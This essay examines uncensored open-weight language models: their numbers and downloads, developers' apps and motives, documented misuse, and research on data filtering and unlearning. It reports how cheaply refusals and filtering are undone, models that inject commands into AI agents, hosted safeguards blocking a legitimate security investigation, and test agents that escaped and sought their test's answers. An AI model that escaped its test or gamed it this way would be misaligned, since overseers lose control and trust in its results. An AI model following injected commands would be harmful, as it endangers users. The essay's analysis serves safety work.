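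Developers can't watch what happens on other people's computers, so researchers look at how many uncensored models people publish, how often people download them, and which apps use them.

### Counting the models

The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The security firm searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for anything published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything published by 15 accounts known for producing many uncensored models. It found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that each hold a model's files or a dataset), which GPT-5 then sorted.

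About 30% were false results. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies made by other people, 547 merged models and 178 malicious datasets. No human checked GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown.

People published about 89 new originals a month over the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. An automated removal tool came out between the two periods, and by early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals. That leaves about 155 a month made in other ways, which suggests that production would have risen somewhat without the tool. But 38% of all originals carried no record of the exact tool or technique, and some of those may also have been made with the tool.

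A long average can also hide growth that was already under way. But *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that growth was slowing in the months before September 2025, so the later jump probably wasn't just the old trend continuing.

At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61% of them had published only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three takes requests from the public. A hobbyist can therefore remove a model's refusals once and lose interest, and the result can still reach thousands of laptops through copies made by strangers. Those copies remain even if the original disappears.

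People mostly alter whatever is popular and fits on their hardware. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the total. The share based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed close to half. 10a Labs attributes this to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models, and found no sign that people were seeking out models because they were Chinese.

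### Why the counts disagree

Other counts used different methods and got different numbers. Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay" and found 8,608 repositories, though "roleplay" doesn't necessarily mean that anyone removed a model's refusals.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started from 1,218 models they knew to be uncensored. They mapped how 17,104 models derived from one another and from particular datasets, then trained software to infer which others lacked safeguards. The software identified 11,598. They checked a random sample of 84 and all were uncensored, so at least 96% of the 11,598 probably are. However, they counted any model without safeguards, including base models that never had refusals to remove. Their most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is a base model released directly by its developer.

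In May 2026, WXXI News carried an NPR report that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration is only one method of removing refusals, so part of the tenfold rise may come from people who switched to it from fine-tuning. A Chinese-language report, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), gives a July figure of over 6,500 models with any of three labels.

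The Irish Times reports that the removal tool's author claimed people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times.

| Source | Counted up to | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Models without safeguards, including base models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching safety-related search terms | 8,608 |
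| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals only | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies only | 8,164 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | "Abliterated" models | over 6,000 |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one tool, according to its author | over 3,500 |
| 何 | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | over 6,500 |

The July figure is about half of 10a Labs' total for March, so the two searches must have looked for different things, and the table can't be used to measure growth.

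The tool author's figure of 3,500 models by May is hard to reconcile with 10a Labs' data. If people used the tool to make a little over half of the roughly 1,500 originals published after its release, they had made about 800 with it by early March. Either they worked much faster after that, or his count includes compressed copies or models that 10a Labs missed. He also has an interest in the tool looking popular.

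All of these counts are small compared with the total number of models on Hugging Face. The site has more than three million public models, according to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*, so 10a Labs' total is about 0.4% of them. Sokhansanj's count was also about 0.4% of the roughly two million models on the site at the time. The share would be higher among language models alone, since the site also hosts models for images, speech and other uses.

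A model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five ordinary models. He picked the altered models to cover the main model families and sizes, so a typical download could comply more or less often.

### Why downloads aren't people

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the models in his count. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people made those downloads, so the figure can't be treated as a number of users.

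One person can account for many downloads. Someone who tries six compressed versions to see which fits their laptop may download six times. A programmer whose test system fetches a copy every night makes 365 downloads a year without typing a question. If the average user made 10 downloads, the 43.1 million downloads would represent about 4 million people. If a few automated systems pushed the average to 100, they would represent about 430,000. The data give no reason to prefer either estimate.

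Download counts can also understate use. Download figures were missing for almost a tenth of the repositories. People can get models from other sites or copy them from a friend's disk, and one download can serve a whole company.

Some people use uncensored models without downloading anything, through a provider that refuses little. 10a Labs describes a company that paid a developer to make an uncensored model and now sells access to it online. In the same study, 110 apps mention Telegram, a messaging service where people can talk to a bot without knowing which model it runs.

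Download counts are more useful for comparing models. At the time of Sokhansanj's count, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all 8,608 repositories of uncensored models combined. Unless ordinary models get far more downloads per user than uncensored ones, most local use probably involves models that still have their trained refusals. The exact share is unknown because these studies don't measure how many people run uncensored models or how many run any model locally.

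### What developers build with uncensored models

10a Labs also looked at GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 apps that build in an uncensored model, recommend one, or use one by default. General chatbots made up 37% of these apps, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. Ninety-two apps, or about 6%, were for erotic role-play or stories.

The study classified 411 of the apps (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classified the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

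Every app got one of those two labels, so none counted as plainly harmless. A program that summarises a solicitor's confidential letters would presumably be "ambiguous" if it used an uncensored model. The definition of "malicious" might also cover some lawful adult fiction. No human checked GPT-5's sorting of the models, and the study doesn't report a check for the apps either. The 25% is best taken as a rough sign that openly harmful projects are a substantial minority.

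It is also weak evidence about users. Together the apps had about 11,600 "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or roughly seven each. Many are probably small projects by one person. The malicious share of use could be far below 25% if one popular chatbot has more users than all the malicious apps combined, or above 25% if criminals use their apps much more than other people use theirs.

### Do people leave the defaults alone?

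Developers seem to choose whatever is easiest to install. They created about 30 of these apps a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, several months before the removal tool increased the supply of models. 10a Labs links the rise to the growth of a popular program for running models locally, which can install any model in its catalogue with one command. The instructions for 43% of the apps mention this program, while 14% mention downloading from Hugging Face directly.

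The timing alone isn't strong evidence, because 10a Labs didn't count apps built on ordinary local models. Those may have multiplied in the same months because more people were writing AI software. The developers' choice of models is stronger evidence. They could choose from thousands of uncensored models, yet 30% of the apps relied on a single family, largely because it was in that program's catalogue.

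People who never change a setting keep at least the trained refusals on an ordinary local model, but not in an app whose developer chose an uncensored one. A parent might install such an app because it is advertised as a private chatbot, without deciding that the children should have one that doesn't refuse.

None of this measures how many home users change their safety settings. The published files can't show this, because two people who download the same model may choose opposite settings. To find out, researchers would need to survey people who run models locally, or collect logs of which model and filter level volunteers use.

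### What people say they want

The reasons people give for running models without safeguards are easier to find than figures on how many people do. Hartford, who develops such models, gives several reasons in his essay *Uncensored Models*. He says that novelists need characters who do evil things, which many models refuse to write, and that erotic role-play between adults is legal. Someone may also want to know how a bomb works out of curiosity, without intending to build one. He objects, too, that models reflect American popular culture and one set of political views, and argues that other countries and groups should be able to have models that reflect theirs.

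The nurse and the novelist each want a model to stop refusing just one kind of request, but the version available to them is uncensored.

Some people give privacy as their reason, but an ordinary local model is just as private, so someone who cares only about privacy gains nothing by removing the refusals. Others may have more than one reason. Someone with an embarrassing medical question, for example, may want to keep it from a company and also avoid a lecture.

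The removal tool's author gives a political reason. He told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate", and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. 何 reports that he has also said most demand comes from legitimate research, but he gives no data for this. General chatbots are the largest group of apps, which is some evidence against his claim, although a researcher may well use a chatbot or no app at all.

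### When a safeguard blocked the defenders

One reason to run your own model is that commercial providers' safeguards can block legitimate security work. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, after AI agents broke into its systems. Its security team wanted to use language models to go through a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading models from commercial providers, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

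The team switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It finished the work in hours and says this would usually take days. The attackers' data and the stolen passwords and keys in the log stayed on the team's systems. The team advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

This case doesn't quite show that uncensored models are necessary, though people often cite it in their favour. Nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that anyone had removed GLM-5.2's refusals. The team needed only a locally run model with its original training to avoid the hosted services' safeguards. The company also says that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

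When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it didn't know which model was responsible and thought it might be an unrestricted open-weight one. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) explains that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards to test their hacking ability, and they escaped and went looking for the test's answers. This was the year's best-documented attack by AI agents without safeguards, and the models were being run by the leading AI company that owned them.

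Companies then drew different lessons. Nvidia announced an alliance for open security tools and argued that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but thought that in some areas open access could easily help attackers more than defenders. He wants rigorous testing before release to determine whether a particular model adds to the risk. Both companies have a commercial interest in the debate, since Nvidia makes the chips that people run open models on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

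A provider can also loosen its safeguards for people it has checked. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that restrict their best hacking models to approved users. An approved investigator might avoid the refusals Hugging Face met. They would still have to send the stolen passwords to another company, and would need approval before the emergency.

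Some security work seems to need a model that never refuses. Someone testing a company's defences may need convincing phishing messages, and the police may want to simulate how a terrorist would plan an attack. A company that sells access to uncensored models told SC Media that defenders have to be able to reproduce harmful behaviour. Critics answered that the service would also help people do harm, and the company had no robust way to check who its customers were.

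### "It's my computer"

Hartford's most general argument applies to any use of a model: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares the model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife, which can all be used however their owners choose. He adds that users are responsible for what they do with the model.

His claim is only about who decides how a model behaves on a person's own machine. He thinks it is good that popular public chatbots resist dangerous questions, and he calls OpenAI's safety training "pretty good" for general purposes.

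The argument from ownership is hard to rebut when it concerns only one person and one machine. If an adult who lives alone removes a model's refusals and uses it to write a grim novel, it is difficult to say whom he has wronged. But the comparison with a car also works against him. Drivers choose where their cars go, yet we still require brakes, a licence and insurance because other people use the road. Owning a model likewise gives someone control over it without settling what happens to everyone else.

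Hartford later had GPT-4 write a rebuttal, and in a follow-up post he judged his own argument stronger. I think the best reply to his argument comes from Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology.

According to 何, she argues that the possible benefits of removing safeguards don't outweigh the risks, and that whoever releases a model loses control of it.

Her second point is that Hartford's principle may justify altering a model on one's own computer without justifying publishing the altered copy. Altering it is an exercise of ownership, but publishing it gives it to strangers on computers the publisher doesn't own, and some of them will want to hurt someone. A defender of publishing could answer that most people lack the skill to alter a model themselves, so a right to do it means little unless somebody shares the result, though this argument has weakened as safeguards have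 become easier to remove.

The principle also assumes that each computer has one user. A parent may own the family computer, but a twelve-year-old may also use it to ask the model questions.

Hartford also has a technical argument. He wants people to be able to build their own rules into a model, and thinks they must start from one without any. Later experiments are evidence against this. The Llama model without refusals that Zhang and colleagues tested often broke the written rules it was given, while Peng and colleagues successfully added restrictions to models that still had their refusals. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals operate inside a model, wants ways to customise a model without removing nearly all of its safeguards, according to 何. That would give the nurse and the novelist most of what they want.

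### Documented harms

There is good evidence that people with harmful aims use or seek out uncensored language models. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about these models on three underground forums, mostly about erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members showed newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that criminals sell to each other. The researchers also found 52 web-based apps running on models without safeguards. Some of the role-play people did with such models involved children.

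WXXI News also reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended the removal tool to a person who wanted help with scam calls. The evidence in both cases is what people wrote online, and neither report describes an attack or a fraud that followed.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a trial in which researchers put terrorism-related requests to a range of open and closed models and found almost no safeguards left on those that had been abliterated. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that he worries more about the abliterated models' tone. Some respond to a bomb plan with cheerful enthusiasm, which could encourage someone with nobody else to talk to. The same tone could be dangerous for someone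 in a crisis who asks about a lethal dose.

None of these accounts traces a completed attack, a fraud or a death to a locally run language model. This is limited reassurance, because such a case would be very hard to recognise. A fraud victim sees an email but not the program that wrote it. A hosted provider may have a record of the conversation, but for a local model the only record is on the offender's computer, if they kept one. Analysts can, however, find abuse images and study how offenders made them. Even for AI in general, Bengio and colleagues say that criminal uses are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

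People who download models from strangers can also become victims. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (November 2026) reported that a security researcher had checked 3.27 million public repositories and found five with malicious contents. In the campaign he studied most closely, someone had hidden a Windows virus inside the model's file and altered the model's instructions so that every answer began with a command. The model otherwise worked normally. Anyone who ran the command installed a program that could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures through the webcam.

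A second campaign, which accounted for three of the five repositories, targeted AI agents that can run commands on a computer. It used hidden instructions to try to make the agent download and run a malicious script without the user copying anything. The researcher couldn't determine what the script contained.

People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, but a download did not necessarily harm anyone. In the first campaign, chatting with the model did no damage unless the user ran the command. In the second, damage occurred only if someone had connected the model to such an agent and the agent carried out the instructions.

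## Can a protection be built into the weights so that it resists removal?

Removing a model's refusals works because the knowledge they withheld is still in the weights. If a model had never learned how to make a particular weapon, removing its refusals or loosening its filter couldn't reveal that knowledge. This would give a locally run model a minimum level of protection, which it otherwise lacks.

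Developers have two main ways to try to build a protection that resists removal. They can filter the training data, or they can make a trained model forget some of what it learned, which researchers call unlearning. Filtering has held up much better in tests, but someone with the right documents could probably undo it for under $100 on the models researchers have tested. Filtering also does little to prevent insults or violent fiction, which a model can write without rare knowledge.

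### Leaving a subject out of the training data

The fullest public test of filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models from scratch and tried to keep some of them from learning dual-use biology, which serves medicine but could also help someone make a biological weapon. To limit the danger of the research itself, they used fairly harmless stand-in topics related to weapons.

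The filter had up to two stages. In the first, software searched every training document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. In the second stage, a small classifier identified which of the remaining documents were really about the unwanted topics, so a news story that mentions pathogens in passing, for example, could also stay in.

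The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they filtered with only the word list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage with more specialist text. For a third, they added the classifier in the final stage, which cut the share removed there to about 5%. They also applied circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods, to the unfiltered model to compare it with filtering.

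Measuring what a model didn't know was surprisingly hard. The standard test, WMDP-Bio, has four answers per question, so random guessing scores 25%. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%. The full test could therefore barely distinguish a model that knew the material from one that picked the longest answer. The researchers removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version that never showed the model the choices together. Instead, software measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

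On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, although the models with circuit breaking scored lower still. Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But these models were weaker than other open-weight models of their size, so the tests might not reveal damage that would matter in a more capable model.

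### How long does the ignorance last?

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and about 305 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with earlier protections.

The filtered models also resisted accidental damage. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles instead, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of the unwanted topics. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's refusals, but it can't add facts that are missing from both the original training data and the new text. A clinic that trains a filtered model on its own notes would therefore keep this protection unless the notes covered the missing subject.

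In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat ten thousand steps as roughly the amount needed to restore the lost knowledge. They estimate that such a run takes only about 10 hours on a single data-centre processor and costs $50.

The documents needed for fine-tuning may be harder to get than the computing power. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP collections and tests cost over $200,000 to make and cover only the harmless stand-in topics. Someone who wanted dangerous material would need enough expertise to recognise it. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how good the documents have to be for fine-tuning to work.

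Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained protein language models on data that left out viral proteins and their close relatives. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from sentences, and can help predict what a mutation will do. The researchers left out the viral data because a model that makes accurate predictions about viruses could help someone design a dangerous one. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, predictions became clearly less accurate for viral proteins but not for other proteins. Most of the loss in accuracy came from one family of viruses.

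Fine-tuning on the filtered-out sequences restored the largest model's performance for between $47 and $79, and the cost rose with model size. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with a modest budget and the right data.

So the protection is strongest against a person who wants to do harm but has neither the documents nor experience training models. It lasts only until someone else removes it and publishes the modified model, as people already do with uncensored models.

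### When the answer is in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. The closed-book version gave models only the questions. The open-book version also included the summary containing the answer, and the filtered models did well on it.

Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how a model handles the subject even when the facts are in the prompt. A model with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one alone, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with an open-book question.

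This weakness matters for locally run models because many people connect them to a search tool or a folder of their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper this way could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues suggest that gaps in the model's knowledge could still matter, because human experts are better than novices at finding and judging answers on the web, and the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

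### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues contrast the success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, where they describe it as ineffective. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI had filtered the training data for hazardous material, especially on biological threats, and had also cut several collections of biology-related text by about half.

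To test the effect of the halving, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. The two models scored about equally on general tests, so gpt-oss should have been worse at biology if the cut had worked. But after the researchers removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

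This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a collection of documents is very different from removing a subject from it. Textbooks, papers and websites repeat the same facts many times, so a model that sees half of them can still learn most of those facts. The comparison is also loose, since gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in other ways that affect their biology scores. Still, the result shows that a developer can truthfully report reducing risky training data without making the model much less knowledgeable.

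When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it relied on tests of how capable an attacker could make the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, then trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model was weaker overall than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI considered below its "High" level of risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model didn't reach that level.

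Such a test is useful because it examines the model an attacker could make, not only the one the developer publishes. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. But the result was reassuring because the model's abilities were limited, not because it resisted tampering, so the reassurance doesn't extend to the more capable open-weight models of 2026.

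### Making a trained model forget

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run. Unlearning would be more convenient because the developer could apply it afterwards. Most unlearning methods train the model further, aiming to disrupt how it handles the unwanted subject and leave everything else unchanged.

A common method called RMU works on the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads a text. In simplified form, it minimises this loss:

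loss = |h(x) − r|² + α × |h(y) − h₀(y)|²

Here x is a text about the unwanted subject and y is any other text. The activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, are h for the model in training and h₀ for the original model. The first part of the formula pushes the activations for x towards r, a random vector that carries no information. The second part keeps the activations for y close to their original values, and α sets how strongly this part counts. Circuit breaking has the same two aims, but it pushes the activations for unwanted texts towards a direction at right angles to their original one instead of towards a random target.

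Such a model can score very badly on the unwanted subject and still relearn it quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without changing them. A little more training can remove the wrapper.

Some developers of these methods have tried to prevent this by simulating tampering during training, so that the subject is hard to recover from the model's weights. Their papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best methods lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked the protected models. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers have reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

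The outside tests were harsher mainly because they were more varied. A defence trained against one narrow kind of tampering may fail when the attacker changes the settings or alters the weights in another way. Its inventor has to anticipate all of these variations, because an attacker needs only one that works. The methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Partly for this reason, O'Brien and colleagues excluded TAR, a well-known method that simulates tampering, from their comparison.

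The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents to contain errors, then mixed these into the last stage of training. The models became slightly slower to learn the real facts, but their test scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

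### Models without medicine

Two more recent experiments used medicine as a stand-in for unwanted knowledge. Small models can learn enough medicine for researchers to measure its loss, and biology is closely enough related that testing it can reveal accidental damage.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A history of a war might contain two paragraphs about field hospitals, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole text. Their method uses a classifier to mark medical words and phrases, replaces them with a placeholder, and trains the model on the rest. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology than removing documents.

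Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two medical exams, while its results in other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably change.

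Some of its answers to everyday health questions were gibberish, but others were coherent and wrong. A model that doesn't know a safe dose of paracetamol may invent one, which could be worse for a frightened parent than a refusal.

Further training can reduce this problem. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Refusals added this way are as easy to remove as any others, but the model would still lack the medical knowledge needed to answer well.

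Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 normal training steps, which lower the loss, they took one step that raised it on some of the medical documents they had removed. Leaving aside some technical refinements, the two kinds of step are:

normal step: w ← w − η × ∇L(kept text)

suppression step: w ← w + c × η × ∇L(removed text)

The weights are w, and ∇L is the direction in which the loss L rises fastest. The size of a normal step is η, and c makes the suppression steps larger. The value of c is 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

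They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the amount of text this took, in millions of tokens:

| Protection | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
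| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression raised the amount twentyfold, while unlearning after training raised it by about half. Suppression was also more effective in larger models, which is encouraging because the models people use are larger still.

But 2.09 million tokens is about as much text as 15 to 20 novels, and anyone can download far more medical research than that. The figures also can't be compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams measured different things. A model may get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style long before it can answer hard questions about their content.

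The size of token filtering's advantage is uncertain too. Glarou and Jaggi found that, in their largest model, undoing token filtering took about twice as much text as undoing document filtering. Rathi and Radford's results for a model nearly twice as large imply that it took almost nine times as much. The teams removed different amounts of text, which may explain part of the difference.

It is also unclear how durability changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in their protein models. All of these experiments used models much smaller than the largest open-weight models.

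### What a model can do without special knowledge

Casper and colleagues describe a pattern in which filtering works for whole technical fields but not for toxicity or niche topics. The evidence for this pattern comes partly from *Deep Ignorance*, which two of them led. The results with medicine also suggest that filtering works for whole fields.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by what each kind of output requires. A technical procedure depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of the training documents. If the developer removes those documents, the model has no other way to learn the facts. An insult requires only ordinary words and some idea of what hurts people. A model can learn both from novels, news reports and advice columns, even if the developer removes openly abusive text.

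Filtering such text can even backfire. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training. Those researchers suggested that a model has to have seen harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Rathi and Radford offer a similar explanation for why their own models didn't have this problem. A model trained without medical text can learn to refuse unfamiliar words, but one trained without toxic text has still seen the words in an insult, so it has to judge how someone is using them.

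Another difficulty with filtering niche topics is that they share many facts with the field around them, which stays in the training data. Models can also learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A filter that removes every article about one procedure may still leave enough scattered pieces for the model to work it out.

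The filter therefore still has to handle most of what a home user might want to adjust. Sexual stories, insults and violent fiction take no rare knowledge to write, so a parent who wants to keep them from a child still has to choose a filter level, and the novelist can still loosen it. Removing a model's knowledge of virology doesn't help someone who has been through a crisis, because a message that encourages self-harm takes no expertise to write.

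The paracetamol question falls in between. The answer is a fact, but it appears in patient leaflets, textbooks and poison-control advice, so a developer would probably have to remove most medical text from the training data to keep a model from learning it. The model would then be useless for the nurse's work, and no setting could change that. A filter lets her permit questions about doses, while a developer who removes the knowledge decides for everyone who downloads the model.

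This inflexibility is acceptable when almost nobody has a good reason to want the knowledge, as with detailed methods for making biological weapons. A developer can build the protection for such subjects into the weights and leave other subjects to [an adjustable filter](#).

### Skills that serve attack and defence

The strongest case against filtering concerns abilities that many people need for good reasons. Finding flaws in software takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. Medicine and biology have separate literatures, yet in the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained, suppression did most damage to answers about medicine but also made answers about biology noticeably worse. Hacking and defence overlap much more, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit one without the other.

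Developers also have a commercial reason not to leave material on software flaws out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is very valuable for legitimate work but could also be used in cyberattacks. A model trained without this material would probably write less secure programs, and it would have been little help to Hugging Face's security team when they had to interpret thousands of actions by an attacker.

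A developer could instead make two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a way to steer knowledge of a dangerous subject into a small group of weights during training, which the developer can delete before publishing the model. Approved users, such as security teams, could have the full version. But a team that can't send stolen passwords to other companies' servers would need the full version on its own machines, and a single leaked copy would give anyone who obtained it the same abilities.

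## Can someone other than the user hold the setting on the user's own device?

Someone else can control a filter on the user's device if they control something the user can't easily replace. Microsoft and Apple supply language models with their operating systems and limit how far app developers can loosen the filters on them. A parent or school can hold the administrator's password, and a phone maker can build hardware that starts only approved software. All these controls weaken once the user can install any program.

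### The filter on Windows' built-in model

Phi Silica is a small language model that Microsoft supplies for Windows. It runs on the PC, so prompts and answers don't go to Microsoft. Microsoft designed it for PCs with a dedicated AI chip and later extended it to ordinary PCs with a suitable graphics processor. An external filter checks prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

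The app's developer chooses the filter's level in the app's code. Each category has its own level, and prompts and answers can have different ones. A developer could therefore let people ask fairly explicit questions about self-harm while keeping a strict limit on the answers. The levels are named after the highest severity they allow, so "low" is strict:

| Level | What the documentation says about it |
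|---|---|
| High | "Not available"; the filter blocks content of severity 3 and above |
| Medium (default) | The app receives content of severity 0 to 3 |
| Low | The app receives content of severity 0 to 1 |

The descriptions of "high" and "medium" contradict each other, because they list severity 3 both as content the filter always blocks and as content the default allows. Microsoft's sample code sets the limit for sexual content in prompts to "high", which isn't available, and the limit for violence to "minimum", which the documentation doesn't explain. A developer would have to test borderline text to find out what the filter always blocks.

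It is also uncertain whether a developer can turn the filter off altogether. The page on levels says it is on by default and mentions only adjusting it. But Microsoft's guide to Phi Silica calls moderation "strongly recommended" and tells developers to always enable it in apps for the public, which suggests they can turn it off.

As with Gemini, the person using the PC gets a slider only if the developer builds one. On a PC without the AI chip, they can delete the model in the Windows settings, but that doesn't let them change how an app filters it. Each developer chooses the filter levels for their own app, so two apps on a family computer can filter the same model differently. Microsoft advises developers to use stricter levels in apps for minors, but parents depend on each developer to follow that advice.

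### Apple's default and permissive guardrails

Apple builds a language model of about 3 billion parameters into its operating systems and lets other companies' apps use it. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* defines the external filter, called "guardrails", as controls that flag sensitive content in the model's input and output. The developer, not the phone's owner, again makes the choice, by selecting the guardrails in the line of code that creates the model.

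By default, the guardrails check everything that goes into the model, including the developer's own instructions, and then check the output. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that the output check should block a harmful answer even if someone has worded the prompt to get past the input check. When the guardrails block something, the app receives an error, and the developer has to decide what the app tells the user.

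The alternative is a permissive setting for transforming text, such as summarising an article. In a forum thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple employee recommended it to developers as a way to "turn the guardrails off", but cautioned that the model might still refuse. The setting therefore removes the external filter but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. On Windows, by contrast, some external filtering remains even at the least restrictive documented setting.

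The permissive setting also works only when the app asks for ordinary text. Many apps instead use guided generation, which makes the model fill in a fixed structure, such as a card with a name and a date of birth. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the developer of a snooker app reports that the filter blocked questions about the player Judd Trump. The permissive setting fixed this for ordinary text but not for guided generation, where the default guardrails still apply. Like the Stable Diffusion checker that blocked pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, the filter seems to have reacted to the name.

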